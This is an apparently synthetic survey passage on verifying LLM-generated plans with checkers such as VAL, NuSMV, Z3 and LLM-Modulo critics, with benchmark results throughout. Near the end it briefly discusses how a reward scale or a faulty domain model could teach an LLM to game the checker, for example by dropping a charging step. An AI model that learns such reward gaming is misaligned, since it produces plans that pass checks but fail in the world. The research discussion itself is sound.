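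Computer scientists first developed temporal logic for programs that run indefinitely, and some formulas mean something different when applied to a plan that ends. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) discusses a rule almost identical to the one about unloading. No finite part of an endless run can break this rule, because the unloading may still come, but a finite plan breaks it by ending before the required unloading happens.

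The difference can also make a rule much weaker than its author intended. Over an endless run, G(F charged) requires the van to be charged infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that over a finite plan, a formula of this form requires only that the fact be true in the last state, so the van could have a flat battery for nearly the whole plan and still satisfy the rule. Dantas and colleagues use the finite reading in their definition of a safe plan because a plan is a finite sequence.

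The automaton takes one look-up per action, but building it can take a lot of computation when the formula is complicated. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, in *LTL Path Checking is Efficiently Parallelizable*, describe a standard method that avoids building one. The checker works backwards from the end of the plan, recording which parts of the formula are true at each step. Each part takes constant time at each step, so the total time grows with the plan's length multiplied by the formula's length. Here too, finding a solution is much harder than checking one. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that deciding whether any sequence satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, and still NP-complete when the sequence's length is limited.

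### What VAL reports

Howey and colleagues built VAL for the 2002 International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans, and then extended it to help people correct plans by hand.

By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed setting lists the actions that failed, and VAL can also show what would have to change. If an action requires several facts, VAL lists only the false ones, which helps when one detail has made a complicated precondition fail. If any one of several facts would be enough, it lists the alternatives. For a numerical condition, it gives the current values.

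For Plan A, the advice would be to make `(charged)` true before step 4. VAL usually leaves the choice of action to the user, but Howey and colleagues also have it repair the plan itself in simple cases, such as when only one action could make the missing fact true. Here that action is `charge`, and inserting it just before step 4 gives Plan B.

VAL can also produce a report with a description of each step, a timeline of the actions and graphs of the changing quantities. Howey and colleagues used it in planning operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander. In their example, the lander draws more power than its solar panels supply, and the graph shows the charge falling below the permitted minimum.

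The same kind of output is now useful to LLMs. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that revises both its plans and its domain model, uses a VAL-style checker. It extracts the number of the failing action, the missing facts and the unmet goals from the checker's output.

### Faults in the checker

A mistake in the checker can also cause a wrong verdict. Abdulaziz and Lammich compared VAL with INVAL, a checker that Patrik Haslum wrote to follow the definition of PDDL more closely, and found faults in both.

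VAL could confuse two different facts. In a domain with objects named O, OA, OB and AOB, it could allow an action that required `(P OA OB)` when only `(P O AOB)` was true, probably because both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this fault to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 of the competition tasks. INVAL could run forever on a domain model whose types formed a cycle.

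Of these faults, only the crashes showed up in the competition tasks, which researchers had used for years. The false acceptance happens only with an unlucky set of names and is probably rare in practice. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the faults to the developers, so current versions may not have them.

Checkers can also disagree because PDDL is unclear. Its grammar lets an author place a type under "either" of two broader types, and checkers seem to interpret this differently. Abdulaziz and Lammich left the feature out of their checker. Timing can also cause problems, because VAL requires a minimum gap between actions that affect each other, and the user chooses its size. If the user sets it to one minute, VAL would reject a plan that leaves only 30 seconds between two such actions, even if 30 seconds is enough.

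Abdulaziz and Lammich separated the meaning of PDDL from the program that applies it. They wrote a mathematical definition of a valid plan in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and proved that their checker follows it, so anyone who wants to know what the checker does can read the definition instead of the code. The definition takes 50 lines, compared with 163 in INVAL and 224 in VAL, although they caution that these counts are only indicative. The definition could still be wrong, so they also proved some facts that should follow from it, including that carrying out a plan with arguments of the right types never produces a malformed state.

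The proved checker is fast enough to be practical. On competition plans, it took at most about five seconds, compared with under one second for VAL and 51 seconds for INVAL. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) contains the definitions and proofs, and the project's website, *PDDL Plan Validator*, gives access to the checkers.

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, by Abdulaziz and Lukas Koller, extends the method to actions that take time. The new checker calculates with exact fractions, so it doesn't need a minimum gap. It was slower than VAL but never took more than a second, and the two agreed on every plan tested. This is some evidence that VAL is reliable, though the tests again used competition domains. Neither proved checker handles continuous change, so a plan that depends on how a battery's charge changes over time still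 has to be checked with VAL or a similar tool.

### Putting the plan into the checker's format

Proofs about a checker don't cover the conversion of the LLM's text into the checker's format. When the LLM only has to list actions from an existing domain model, a strict parser can limit conversion errors by rejecting any step that doesn't exactly match one of those actions. The parser should report a plan containing such a step as unreadable rather than invalid, because "invalid" would suggest that the checker had tested it.

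One tool may also be able to read a file that another cannot. Laule and colleagues use VAL to find syntax errors because it gives line numbers, but they also run the first stage of Fast Downward, a conventional planner, because it is stricter.

The risk grows when an LLM writes everything that the checker reads. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested this setup in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. They used NuSMV, a model checker, which tests whether every possible run of a described system satisfies a temporal formula. They took plans from PlanBench, a benchmark for LLM planning, and simplified its verification task to deciding only whether each plan was valid.

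The LLM received the actions, the starting situation, the goal and the plan in ordinary language, along with one worked example. It then had to write a NuSMV file with a true-or-false variable for each fact, a starting value for each variable, and a counter that moved through the actions in order. Each action's preconditions became conditions on its effects. The goal became the formula F(goal), which means the goal is true at some point. NuSMV then returned a verdict. If errors in the file prevented a check, the researchers recorded "unknown". For comparison, they also asked each LLM directly whether the plan was valid.

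| LLM | Method | Unknown | Correct verdicts, without unknowns | Accepted plans that were valid | Valid plans accepted, without unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | direct answer | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 | NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | direct answer | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Both LLMs did better when they judged plans directly than when they wrote files for NuSMV. The difference was large for GPT-4o. Of the plans accepted, 3% were invalid when it judged them directly and 41% were invalid when it wrote the files. The files described something other than the task, and NuSMV checked what they described. A fault in NuSMV itself is very unlikely to explain the errors.

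The NuSMV results look better because Ramani and colleagues left plans with an "unknown" result out of their scores. They argued that this gives a clearer picture of performance on the plans that NuSMV could decide. They also reported the number of unknowns. If every unknown counts as a failure, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV falls from 95.9% to about 89%, and GPT-4o's from 52.1% to about 34%. Someone deciding whether to send out a van has to treat an unknown as "don't go yet", which causes a delay but doesn't let a bad plan through.

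Ramani and colleagues still prefer the formal method, because an LLM's direct judgement comes with no guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee covers only the file it checks, which the same LLM wrote. Ramani and colleagues acknowledge that some of GPT-5's files passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan, and they didn't measure how often this happened. GPT-5 ran on a low reasoning setting. Newer LLMs would probably write better files, but also give better direct answers.

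The recipe for the files also has weaknesses. Suppose someone adds an impossible `unload` to the start of Plan B, when the box isn't yet in the van. The step-by-step algorithm rejects the plan at once. In the NuSMV file, a failed precondition only prevents the action's effects. If the recipe is followed literally, the counter still moves on to the next action. The rest of the plan then runs normally and reaches the goal, so NuSMV accepts the invalid plan.

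F(goal) is also too weak for checking a particular plan. If the goal is only to have the box at the clinic, the plan load, drive, unload, load satisfies the formula because the box is at the clinic after the third action, even though the fourth puts it back in the van. De Giacomo and Vardi use F(goal) to test whether a task has any plan, which is correct because a plan can stop as soon as it reaches the goal. Checking a particular plan requires F(last ∧ goal), where "last" is true only at the final step.

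Programmers can avoid both mistakes by writing the conversion from PDDL to NuSMV once, as ordinary code, and testing it on plans with known outcomes. The LLM then only has to supply the list of actions. The program can print in plain words the list the checker received, so that a person can compare it with what the LLM proposed.

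## Letting the LLM try again until a plan passes

When a checker rejects a plan, a generate-and-test loop asks the LLM for another, and repeats this until a plan passes or the limit on attempts is reached. In the van example, the LLM might propose Plan A, be told that the charge is missing, and then propose Plan B.

### The LLM-Modulo framework

LLM-Modulo, by Kambhampati and colleagues, is the best-known version of this loop. Each of its critics tests one aspect of the LLM's plan. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes, whether the timetable works and whether there are enough resources. VAL can serve as the hard critic for a PDDL task. Soft critics evaluate style and preferences, and can be LLMs because the plan's correctness doesn't depend on them. The system returns a plan once it passes every hard critic.

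For the van, VAL could test the actions, a few lines of code could add up the minutes, and an automaton could check that the pharmacist signs before the van leaves. An LLM could comment on how busy the roads are.

A controller merges the critics' feedback into one message. If VAL reports a missing charge and the timetable critic reports that the trip is 20 minutes too long, the message should include both problems, or the LLM may fix one by making the other worse. When the LLM keeps returning small variations on a failed idea, the controller can also prompt it for a different kind of plan.

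People have two jobs in this design. An expert builds the domain model once per domain, with an LLM suggesting actions, preconditions and effects. The user fills in details missing from the request once per problem, such as which clinic the box is for. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself because reading every failed plan would take too long and because they worry about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Someone who keeps prompting an LLM until the plan looks right may be supplying the solution without noticing.

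The soundness of LLM-Modulo comes from its hard critics. If these are C₁, …, Cₙ, the guarantee is

returned ⇒ passes C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ

which says nothing about any requirement without a critic. Completeness depends on the LLM's guesses and is harder to achieve. In early experiments by Kambhampati and colleagues, with VAL's feedback and up to 15 rounds, the LLM solved 82% of tasks in Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks, and 70% in a domain about delivering packages. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and facts. VAL works equally well whatever the names are, so the low score was due to the LLM's guesses.

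Kambhampati and colleagues admit that a conventional planner would have solved these tasks with far less computation. They see LLM-Modulo as more useful for problems that no planner's language can fully express. Their example is NASA mission planning, where each specialist can only confirm that they have no objection to a plan, and nobody can certify the whole plan.

### What to tell the LLM after a rejection

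A critic can report only that the plan failed, or it can identify the first error or list every error. It can also suggest a correction. Fresh sampling instead sends the LLM the original request again, without any feedback.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared these options using GPT-4 on 100 tasks each from Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, the Game of 24 and graph colouring. In the Game of 24, the LLM has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The loops ran for up to 15 rounds, and each new prompt contained all the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The table shows the share of tasks that ended with a correct answer.

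| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticises its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound checker, yes or no | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound checker, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound checker, all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Sound checker, 15 fresh samples | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
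| Sound checker, 25 fresh samples | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

A sound checker helped in every domain. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. That fits three of the domains, where results for the different kinds of feedback differed by at most four points. With 100 tasks, differences that small could easily be chance.

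It doesn't fit Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87% and even 25 fresh samples reached only 72%. Those gaps are too large to be chance. A likely reason is that a failed precondition in Blocksworld often shows how to fix the plan. If a block can't move because another block is on top of it, the LLM should move the upper block first. Being told that two linked points are both red helps much less with colouring a whole network. The van's missing charge is more like the Blocksworld case.

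Gundawar and colleagues also found that feedback matters when they asked GPT-4o mini, a small LLM from 2024, to find meeting times that suited several people's calendars. Yes-or-no feedback did consistently worse than a full list of clashes, but naming only the first clash did about as well as the full list. So reporting the first error is a sensible default for plans.

Fresh sampling does have an advantage in cost. Suppose the task description takes b tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) and each failed attempt with its feedback adds c tokens to the next prompt. Over k rounds, the LLM has to read

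kb + c·k(k − 1)/2

tokens if every prompt includes the full history, but only kb if every prompt is the original request. At 15 rounds, the history adds 105c. The saving can pay for more attempts.

When Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for several candidate meeting times in each round, its score after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 87.4%, although this also meant checking many more candidates. In a travel-planning test, they removed a hotel from the LLM's list once a critic had shown that it broke the rules, for example by requiring at least seven nights for a five-night stay. That raised GPT-4o's score from 21% to 36% but barely helped GPT-4o mini.

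### What went wrong when GPT-4 was the judge

Self-critique lowered GPT-4's score in three of the four domains. To find out why, Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 answers they already knew to be right or wrong and counted how often it misjudged them.

| Domain | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) | 87.0% |
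| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) | 72.4% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) | 71.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) | 79.6% |

When GPT-4 judged answers in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected nearly all of them. Its accuracy still looks respectable because most of the answers were wrong. In a loop, a judge like this can reject a correct answer and ask for another, and the system may end on a worse one. A sound checker avoids this problem because it accepts the first correct answer it receives.

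The Blocksworld figures are inconsistent. The two kinds of mistake add up to 88 out of 500, which would make the accuracy 82.4% instead of the reported 71.8%. With either figure, GPT-4 accepted most of the correct plans in this domain, the only one where self-critique raised the score. But it also accepted nearly a fifth of the wrong plans, so some users would have received an invalid plan that GPT-4 had approved.

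GPT-4's explanations were unreliable too. In graph colouring it cited links that didn't exist, and in the planning domains it often misjudged whether a precondition was true. When Stechly and colleagues asked it to reason step by step before giving a verdict, its accuracy in the Game of 24 rose from 87% to 98.8%. The score of the whole loop rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% with a sound checker. The same change didn't help in graph colouring or Blocksworld, where the loop scored 0% and 53%.

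### How much more attempts can help

Suppose that each attempt at a task passes with probability p, regardless of what happened in the other attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1 and k = 15, this probability is about 79%, so an LLM that fails nine times in ten would usually succeed within 15 attempts if a sound checker tested each plan.

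Real results fall well short of this prediction. The table applies the formula to GPT-4's single-answer scores and compares the predictions with Stechly and colleagues' results.

| Domain | One answer | 15 samples: formula | 15 samples: actual | 25 samples: formula | 25 samples: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 72% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 99% | 44% |
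| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | over 99% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 64% | 14% |

The formula is right for a single task, but 40% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. If GPT-4 had an 80% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average would also be 40%, but it could never solve more than 50% of them, however many attempts it had. The success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks i, which is lower than the formula gives for the average p unless every task is equally hard. In the Game of 24, 150 samples solved only 70% of the tasks, while the formula gives more than 99%. Anyone deciding how many attempts to allow should therefore measure p separately for easy and hard tasks.

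The formula also applies only if the attempts differ. An LLM's temperature setting controls how random its output is, and at zero the same prompt gives much the same answer each time. The formula doesn't hold with feedback either, because each message changes the chance that the next attempt will pass.

If a task has no valid plan, p is zero and every attempt fails, but running out of budget doesn't show whether a valid plan exists. The formula measures success only if the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a bad plan. Otherwise, extra attempts also give bad plans more chances to pass.

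Using a better LLM is the most dependable way to raise p. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared six ways of prompting and three agent designs across four LLMs, in 1,800 runs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an initial outline raised success by up to 20 points for three of the LLMs, but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Overall, the choice of LLM made more difference than the prompt or the design.

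### "Guaranteed correct" by which checks?

The best tests of LLM-Modulo outside classical planning involve trips and meetings. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) uses 180 requests from a benchmark called TravelPlanner, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, for $1,400. The LLM receives lists of flights, hotels and restaurants and has up to ten rounds to write an itinerary that passes every critic. With the critics, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from zero to 5%. Gundawar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 Turbo with critics beat GPT-4 Turbo without them, but it did so by only nine itineraries to eight.

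The scheduling study covers the same travel benchmark and three other tasks: visiting several cities by direct flight, meeting friends around a city, and finding a time that is free in several people's calendars. Each cell shows the success rate for a single answer, followed by the rate for ten rounds with critics.

| LLM | TravelPlanner | City trips | Meeting friends | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
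| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% → 15.0% | 6.2% → 12.1% | 32.8% → 51.9% | 36.9% → 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% → 23.9% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 56.1% → 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% → 25.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% | 57.1% → 69.5% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Critics raised every score, and with them GPT-4o mini outscored GPT-4o working alone on calendar tasks. The paper also claims that "every output generated is guaranteed correct", but later says, more carefully, that every solution "is deemed correct by the critics". The first claim follows from the second only if the critics check everything that matters.

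The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code, so a plan that passed them all counted as correct almost by definition. The percentages therefore mostly measure how often the LLM found a passing plan within ten rounds. They can't show whether the scoring code omits a requirement or gets one wrong.

The calendar code originally compared each answer with a single stored solution, although some tasks had several possible meeting times. Gundawar and colleagues noticed this and changed the code to accept any of them. If they had used the original version as a critic, the loop would have rejected good answers and asked the LLM to correct them.

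In the task about meeting friends, the aim is to see as many as possible. Apart from a format check, the paper describes a single critic, which tests whether each friend is available and the traveller can get there in time. A plan to see only one friend would pass if that meeting were feasible, so the critic doesn't guarantee that the traveller sees as many friends as possible.

The travel benchmark also seems to have assigned New York listings to other cities. In a sample exchange, GPT-4o mini books a "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute" for the stay in Myrtle Beach, and the critics reject it only because its minimum stay is too long. The example itinerary in the prompt puts a guest in a room in Bushwick, another part of Brooklyn, during a visit to Charlotte, North Carolina. These errors are harmless within the benchmark, where plans only have to fit its data, but a traveller who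 relied on the guarantee would have a room in the wrong city.

Leaving out critics weakens the guarantee further. When the travel study used only the critics for hard constraints, 5.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's itineraries met all of those constraints, but only 1.6% also followed the benchmark's common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. The guarantee covers only plans that pass, so the system also has to withhold those that never do. With GPT-4 Turbo, about four in five of the 180 itineraries still broke a rule when the rounds ran out, but the study scored them anyway. A system for real travellers should instead report that it found no plan.

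### Newer LLMs as planners and judges

Kambhampati and colleagues argued for LLM-Modulo on the premise that LLMs can't plan. In their view, an LLM mostly recalls plans similar to ones in its training data, which would explain why it does so much worse when the names in a task are changed. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 Blocksworld tasks but none of the 600 in Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the names.

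Results from Corrêa and colleagues contradict that premise. In their tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best conventional planner. The 360 tasks came from eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and each LLM had one attempt per task and no tools. The researchers also made a second version of every task, in which they replaced all the names with random strings.

| Planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
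|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks without the names. Some of its success may still be recall, because its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it never recognised. "LLMs can't plan" is no longer a good description of what the best LLMs achieve, whatever they are doing internally.

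The conventional planner still needs much less computing power. It runs on one processor core and often finishes in seconds, while the LLMs need clusters of specialised chips. The two also do well on different tasks. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, against 31. A system could run both and check their plans with VAL. It would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks, which is the total from taking the better score in each domain.

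LLMs have also become much better at judging plans, at least short ones. In the PlanBench test by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5's direct verdicts were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4 study used other tasks and prompts, so its results aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain. The old finding that self-critique makes results worse probably doesn't hold for current LLMs on tasks like these.

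However, PlanBench is easy by current standards. Corrêa and colleagues note that its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while current LLMs produce valid plans of more than 200 steps. GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for a domain about lifts. A judge that is right 99.6% of the time on short plans may do much worse on plans with hundreds of steps or more.

A program like VAL can track every step of such a plan, and it costs far less to run than another LLM call. Without VAL, a user would have had little way to tell which tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved. As LLMs improve, a loop may need fewer rounds, but someone still has to decide whether to act on a particular plan.

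### Using verdicts to improve the LLM

In the methods described so far, each rejection affects the LLM's plans only until the task ends. The LLM can also learn from a checker's verdicts, so that fewer of its later plans fail.

Kumar and Cohen do this by adding short corrections to the prompt. They give the LLM practice tasks, find the first impossible action in each plan, and have a simulator work out what was possible at that point. For example, if the LLM tried to walk through a wall from square (3,4) of a grid, they add that it can only go north or south from (3,4). The corrections stay in the prompt for all later tasks. The table compares DeepSeek V3's result after 60 practice tasks with the best result from the other prompting methods they tried.

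| Domain | Plans with no impossible action: best alternative | With corrections | Plans that also reach the goal: best alternative | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 59% | 89% | 45% | 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 7% | 40% | 5% | 21% |
| Warehouse grid, no boxes | 25% | 63% | 13% | 49% |
| Warehouse grid, one box to push | 36% | 46% | 15% | 20% |
| Blocksworld | 51% | 68% | 51% | 66% |

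On the 8×8 grid, about 2,000 characters of corrections worked better than 20,000 characters of complete worked examples, with which only 9% of plans reached the goal. Corrections mostly teach the LLM which actions are possible and help less with looking ahead. In the maze, almost half of the plans that contained only possible actions still failed to reach the goal.

The quality of the corrections also matters. In a separate maze test with Claude Haiku 4.5, 57% of plans had no impossible actions when the simulator provided accurate corrections. That fell to 36% when the researchers replaced half of the corrections with random errors, and to 35% when a stronger LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the corrections instead.

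This method needs a checker only during practice, so using it afterwards takes little compute. But later plans are not guaranteed to be valid, and even on the easiest grid 11% of them contained an impossible action. The corrections work best when added to a generate-and-test loop. They reduce the number of rounds by raising p, and the checker still catches the remaining failures.

Verdicts can also be used to train the LLM. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small LLM with 1.7 billion parameters on ten planning domains. They first trained it to imitate plans from a conventional planner. After three passes through the training data, 82.9% of its plans for new tasks in those domains were valid.

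They then trained another version with one pass of imitation and one pass of reinforcement learning, a method that makes an LLM more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. For each task, the LLM wrote three plans and VAL's verdict set the reward:

| Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| valid plan | +1.0 |
| every action possible, but goal not reached | +0.1 |
| an action's precondition is false | −0.1 |
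| unreadable, or any other failure | 0 |

This version reached 78.1%. It needed fewer passes through the data, but each pass with VAL took about five times as long, so it saved no time overall. Its advantage is that the second stage needs only tasks and a checker, not example plans. Oddly, the reward scale scores an unreadable plan higher than a readable one with a false precondition. That could in principle teach an LLM to write unreadable plans when it is uncertain, though there is no sign of this in the results.

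Neither version produced a single valid plan in two domains that were missing from the training data. The plans were mostly well-formed and rarely broke a precondition, but they wandered or looped without reaching the goal. Both versions behaved this way, so the reward wasn't the cause. Belcamino and colleagues caution that they tested only one small LLM on two new domains, and that a larger LLM with more varied training might do better. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) describes a related method, PDDL-INSTRUCT, which trains LLMs to reason through each action while a verifier checks the steps. The paper predicts that such training will reduce the number of rounds that a loop like LLM-Modulo needs.

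An LLM trained on a checker's verdicts also learns the mistakes in the domain model. If the model's `drive` action doesn't use up the charge, Plan A earns the full reward, and the LLM learns to leave out the charging step.

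## When no plan passes

A generate-and-test loop can use up its attempts without finding a plan that passes. If this happens with the van, there are three possible explanations:

- No plan would work. Perhaps someone has removed the clinic's charger and the depot has none, so the van can't get home.
- A working plan exists, but the LLM never proposed it and kept returning versions of Plan A.
- The LLM proposed a working plan, but the checker rejected it, perhaps because the written rules still require a parking permit that the clinic abolished last year.

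The right response depends on why no plan passed. If no plan would work, the manager has to change the request. If a working plan exists but the LLM missed it, another planner may find it. If the rules are wrong, somebody has to correct them.

The loop can't tell which explanation is right. Let L be the plans that the LLM proposed, V the plans that the checker accepts and W the plans that would work in the world. An empty result means only that

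L ∩ V = ∅

The checker can reject every plan when W is empty, when L contains nothing from W, or when L contains a plan from W that is missing from V. The checker can only remove plans from L, so its verdicts give no information about plans the LLM never wrote. Repeated failures don't show that W is empty either, because an LLM can fail many times in a row even when each attempt has some chance of passing. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Thought of Search* that limiting the number of rounds makes a loop like LLM-Modulo stop, but doesn't make it complete.

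### Whether LLMs recognise impossible tasks

The simplest remedy is to let the LLM answer that a task is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable. They made the unsolvable tasks by slightly changing solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city or asking for a tower of blocks that loops back on itself. The LLMs couldn't see the PDDL rules, but their instructions included a way to declare a task unsolvable. Of the 1,800 runs with four LLMs, 360 were on unsolvable tasks.

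The LLMs recognised that no plan existed in only 32 of the 360 runs on unsolvable tasks, or 9%. Thirteen of the 32 came from a single task, in which a robot could never pick up a ball. On the solvable tasks, the LLMs falsely claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 runs. These LLMs' claims that a task was impossible were therefore rare but nearly always correct.

The 9% comes from older LLMs without training in long reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it is not an estimate for current LLMs. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods were designed for LLMs of that kind. Early reasoning LLMs weren't much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks, and 16% when random names replaced the usual ones. o1-preview also sometimes called solvable tasks impossible.

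Newer LLMs do better, although the scores aren't directly comparable because the tests use agent tasks instead of PDDL puzzles. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 LLMs pairs of similar tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. On average, they handled 80.6% of the tasks to carry out correctly, but only 59.1% of the tasks to decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that wasn't worse at declining. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that LLMs are much better at noticing an explicit contradiction than at noticing missing information. For example, they would probably spot a request to arrive both before noon and after one o'clock more often than a missing charger.

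*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed a tool that each task seemed to need, and the best of nine LLMs wrongly carried on with 23.5% of the tasks. But removing a tool that looks essential doesn't prove that no plan exists. GPT-5.5 was scored as correctly completing 223 tasks labelled infeasible, perhaps because it found other ways to do them or because the scoring was too lenient.

Better software around the LLM can help. *HERA* (2026) describes a method that adapts this software to an LLM's past failures. The method raised the share of infeasible tasks that the LLM correctly declined from 61.7% to 83.3%, and the share of feasible tasks that it completed from 68.3% to 76.7%. But the LLM still missed about one infeasible task in six, so it can't settle whether a task is infeasible when no plan passes.

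### Searching the whole domain model

A complete planner can tell whether the LLM missed a plan that the rules allow, because it searches the same domain model systematically. If neither the clinic nor the depot has a charger, the van can reach only five states:

| Van | Box | Charged? |
|---|---|---|
| depot | depot | yes |
| depot | in the van | yes |
| clinic | depot | no |
| clinic | in the van | no |
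| clinic | clinic | no |

Every action allowed in these states leads to a state in the table. No state in the table has the van at the depot and the box at the clinic, so no plan of any length works under these rules.

Realistic tasks have far more states, and a planner may run out of time before it has searched them all, which leaves open whether a valid plan exists. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), the conventional planner Fast Downward solved only 13 of 48 difficult Blocksworld tasks within 300 seconds, but GPT-5.2 solved all 48. Corrêa and colleagues gave the planner Scorpion Maidu 30 minutes per task, and it still failed on at least 21 of the sandwich-making tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved.

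### Solver-based travel planning

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, applied this kind of search to TravelPlanner, the travel benchmark that Gundawar and colleagues used. Their LLM doesn't write the itinerary. It turns the request into a list of conditions in plain words, then turns each condition into code. For a five-day trip to two cities, with days numbered from 0 and t₀, t₁ and t₂ as the days of the three journeys, the conditions are

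t₀ = 0,  t₂ = 4,  t₀ < t₁ < t₂

The code passes these conditions to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic conditions true. Z3 can find such values, prove that none exist, or run out of time.

With Claude 3 Opus as the LLM, this system produced a correct itinerary for 93.9% of 1,000 test requests. The best result that Hao and colleagues cite for LLM-Modulo is 65%, with o1-preview. They write that their method is "guaranteed to generate a plan if it exists", but this is true only if the LLM translates the request correctly and the solver has enough time. With GPT-4, the system returned no itinerary for about 8% of the 1,180 requests in the two test sets, although every request had a solution. Hao and colleagues attribute only 1.3% to the solver's 30-minute limit. Most of the other failures probably came from translation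 errors, such as code that crashed or conditions stricter than the request.

When the conditions can't all be true, Z3 can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the conditions that can't all be true together. Suppose the van needs 70 minutes for each drive and 60 for charging. The round trip takes at least 200 minutes, so the manager's three-hour limit can't be met. The core would contain the time limit, the driving and charging times, and the rule that the van must charge before returning. The pharmacist's signature has nothing to do with the conflict, but it could still appear in the core because solvers don't always return the smallest one.

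In one of Hao and colleagues' examples, the core showed that the first journey had no valid flight. The LLM looked up the flights, found none between St. Petersburg and Rockford, and suggested a different city. The researchers tested such repairs on 39 impossible requests for trips in Christmas week 2023. Some simulated users accepted every suggestion, while others refused to change one thing, such as the budget. The table shows how often the system found a feasible trip within ten rounds.

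| System | Feasible trip found |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 78.6% |
| Without the unsatisfiable core | 63.7% |
| Without the solver | 25.2% |

The core helped, but testing each revised request with a solver helped much more. Twenty-seven of the 39 requests had more than one problem. A core may reveal only one of them, so fixing it can leave others unsolved.

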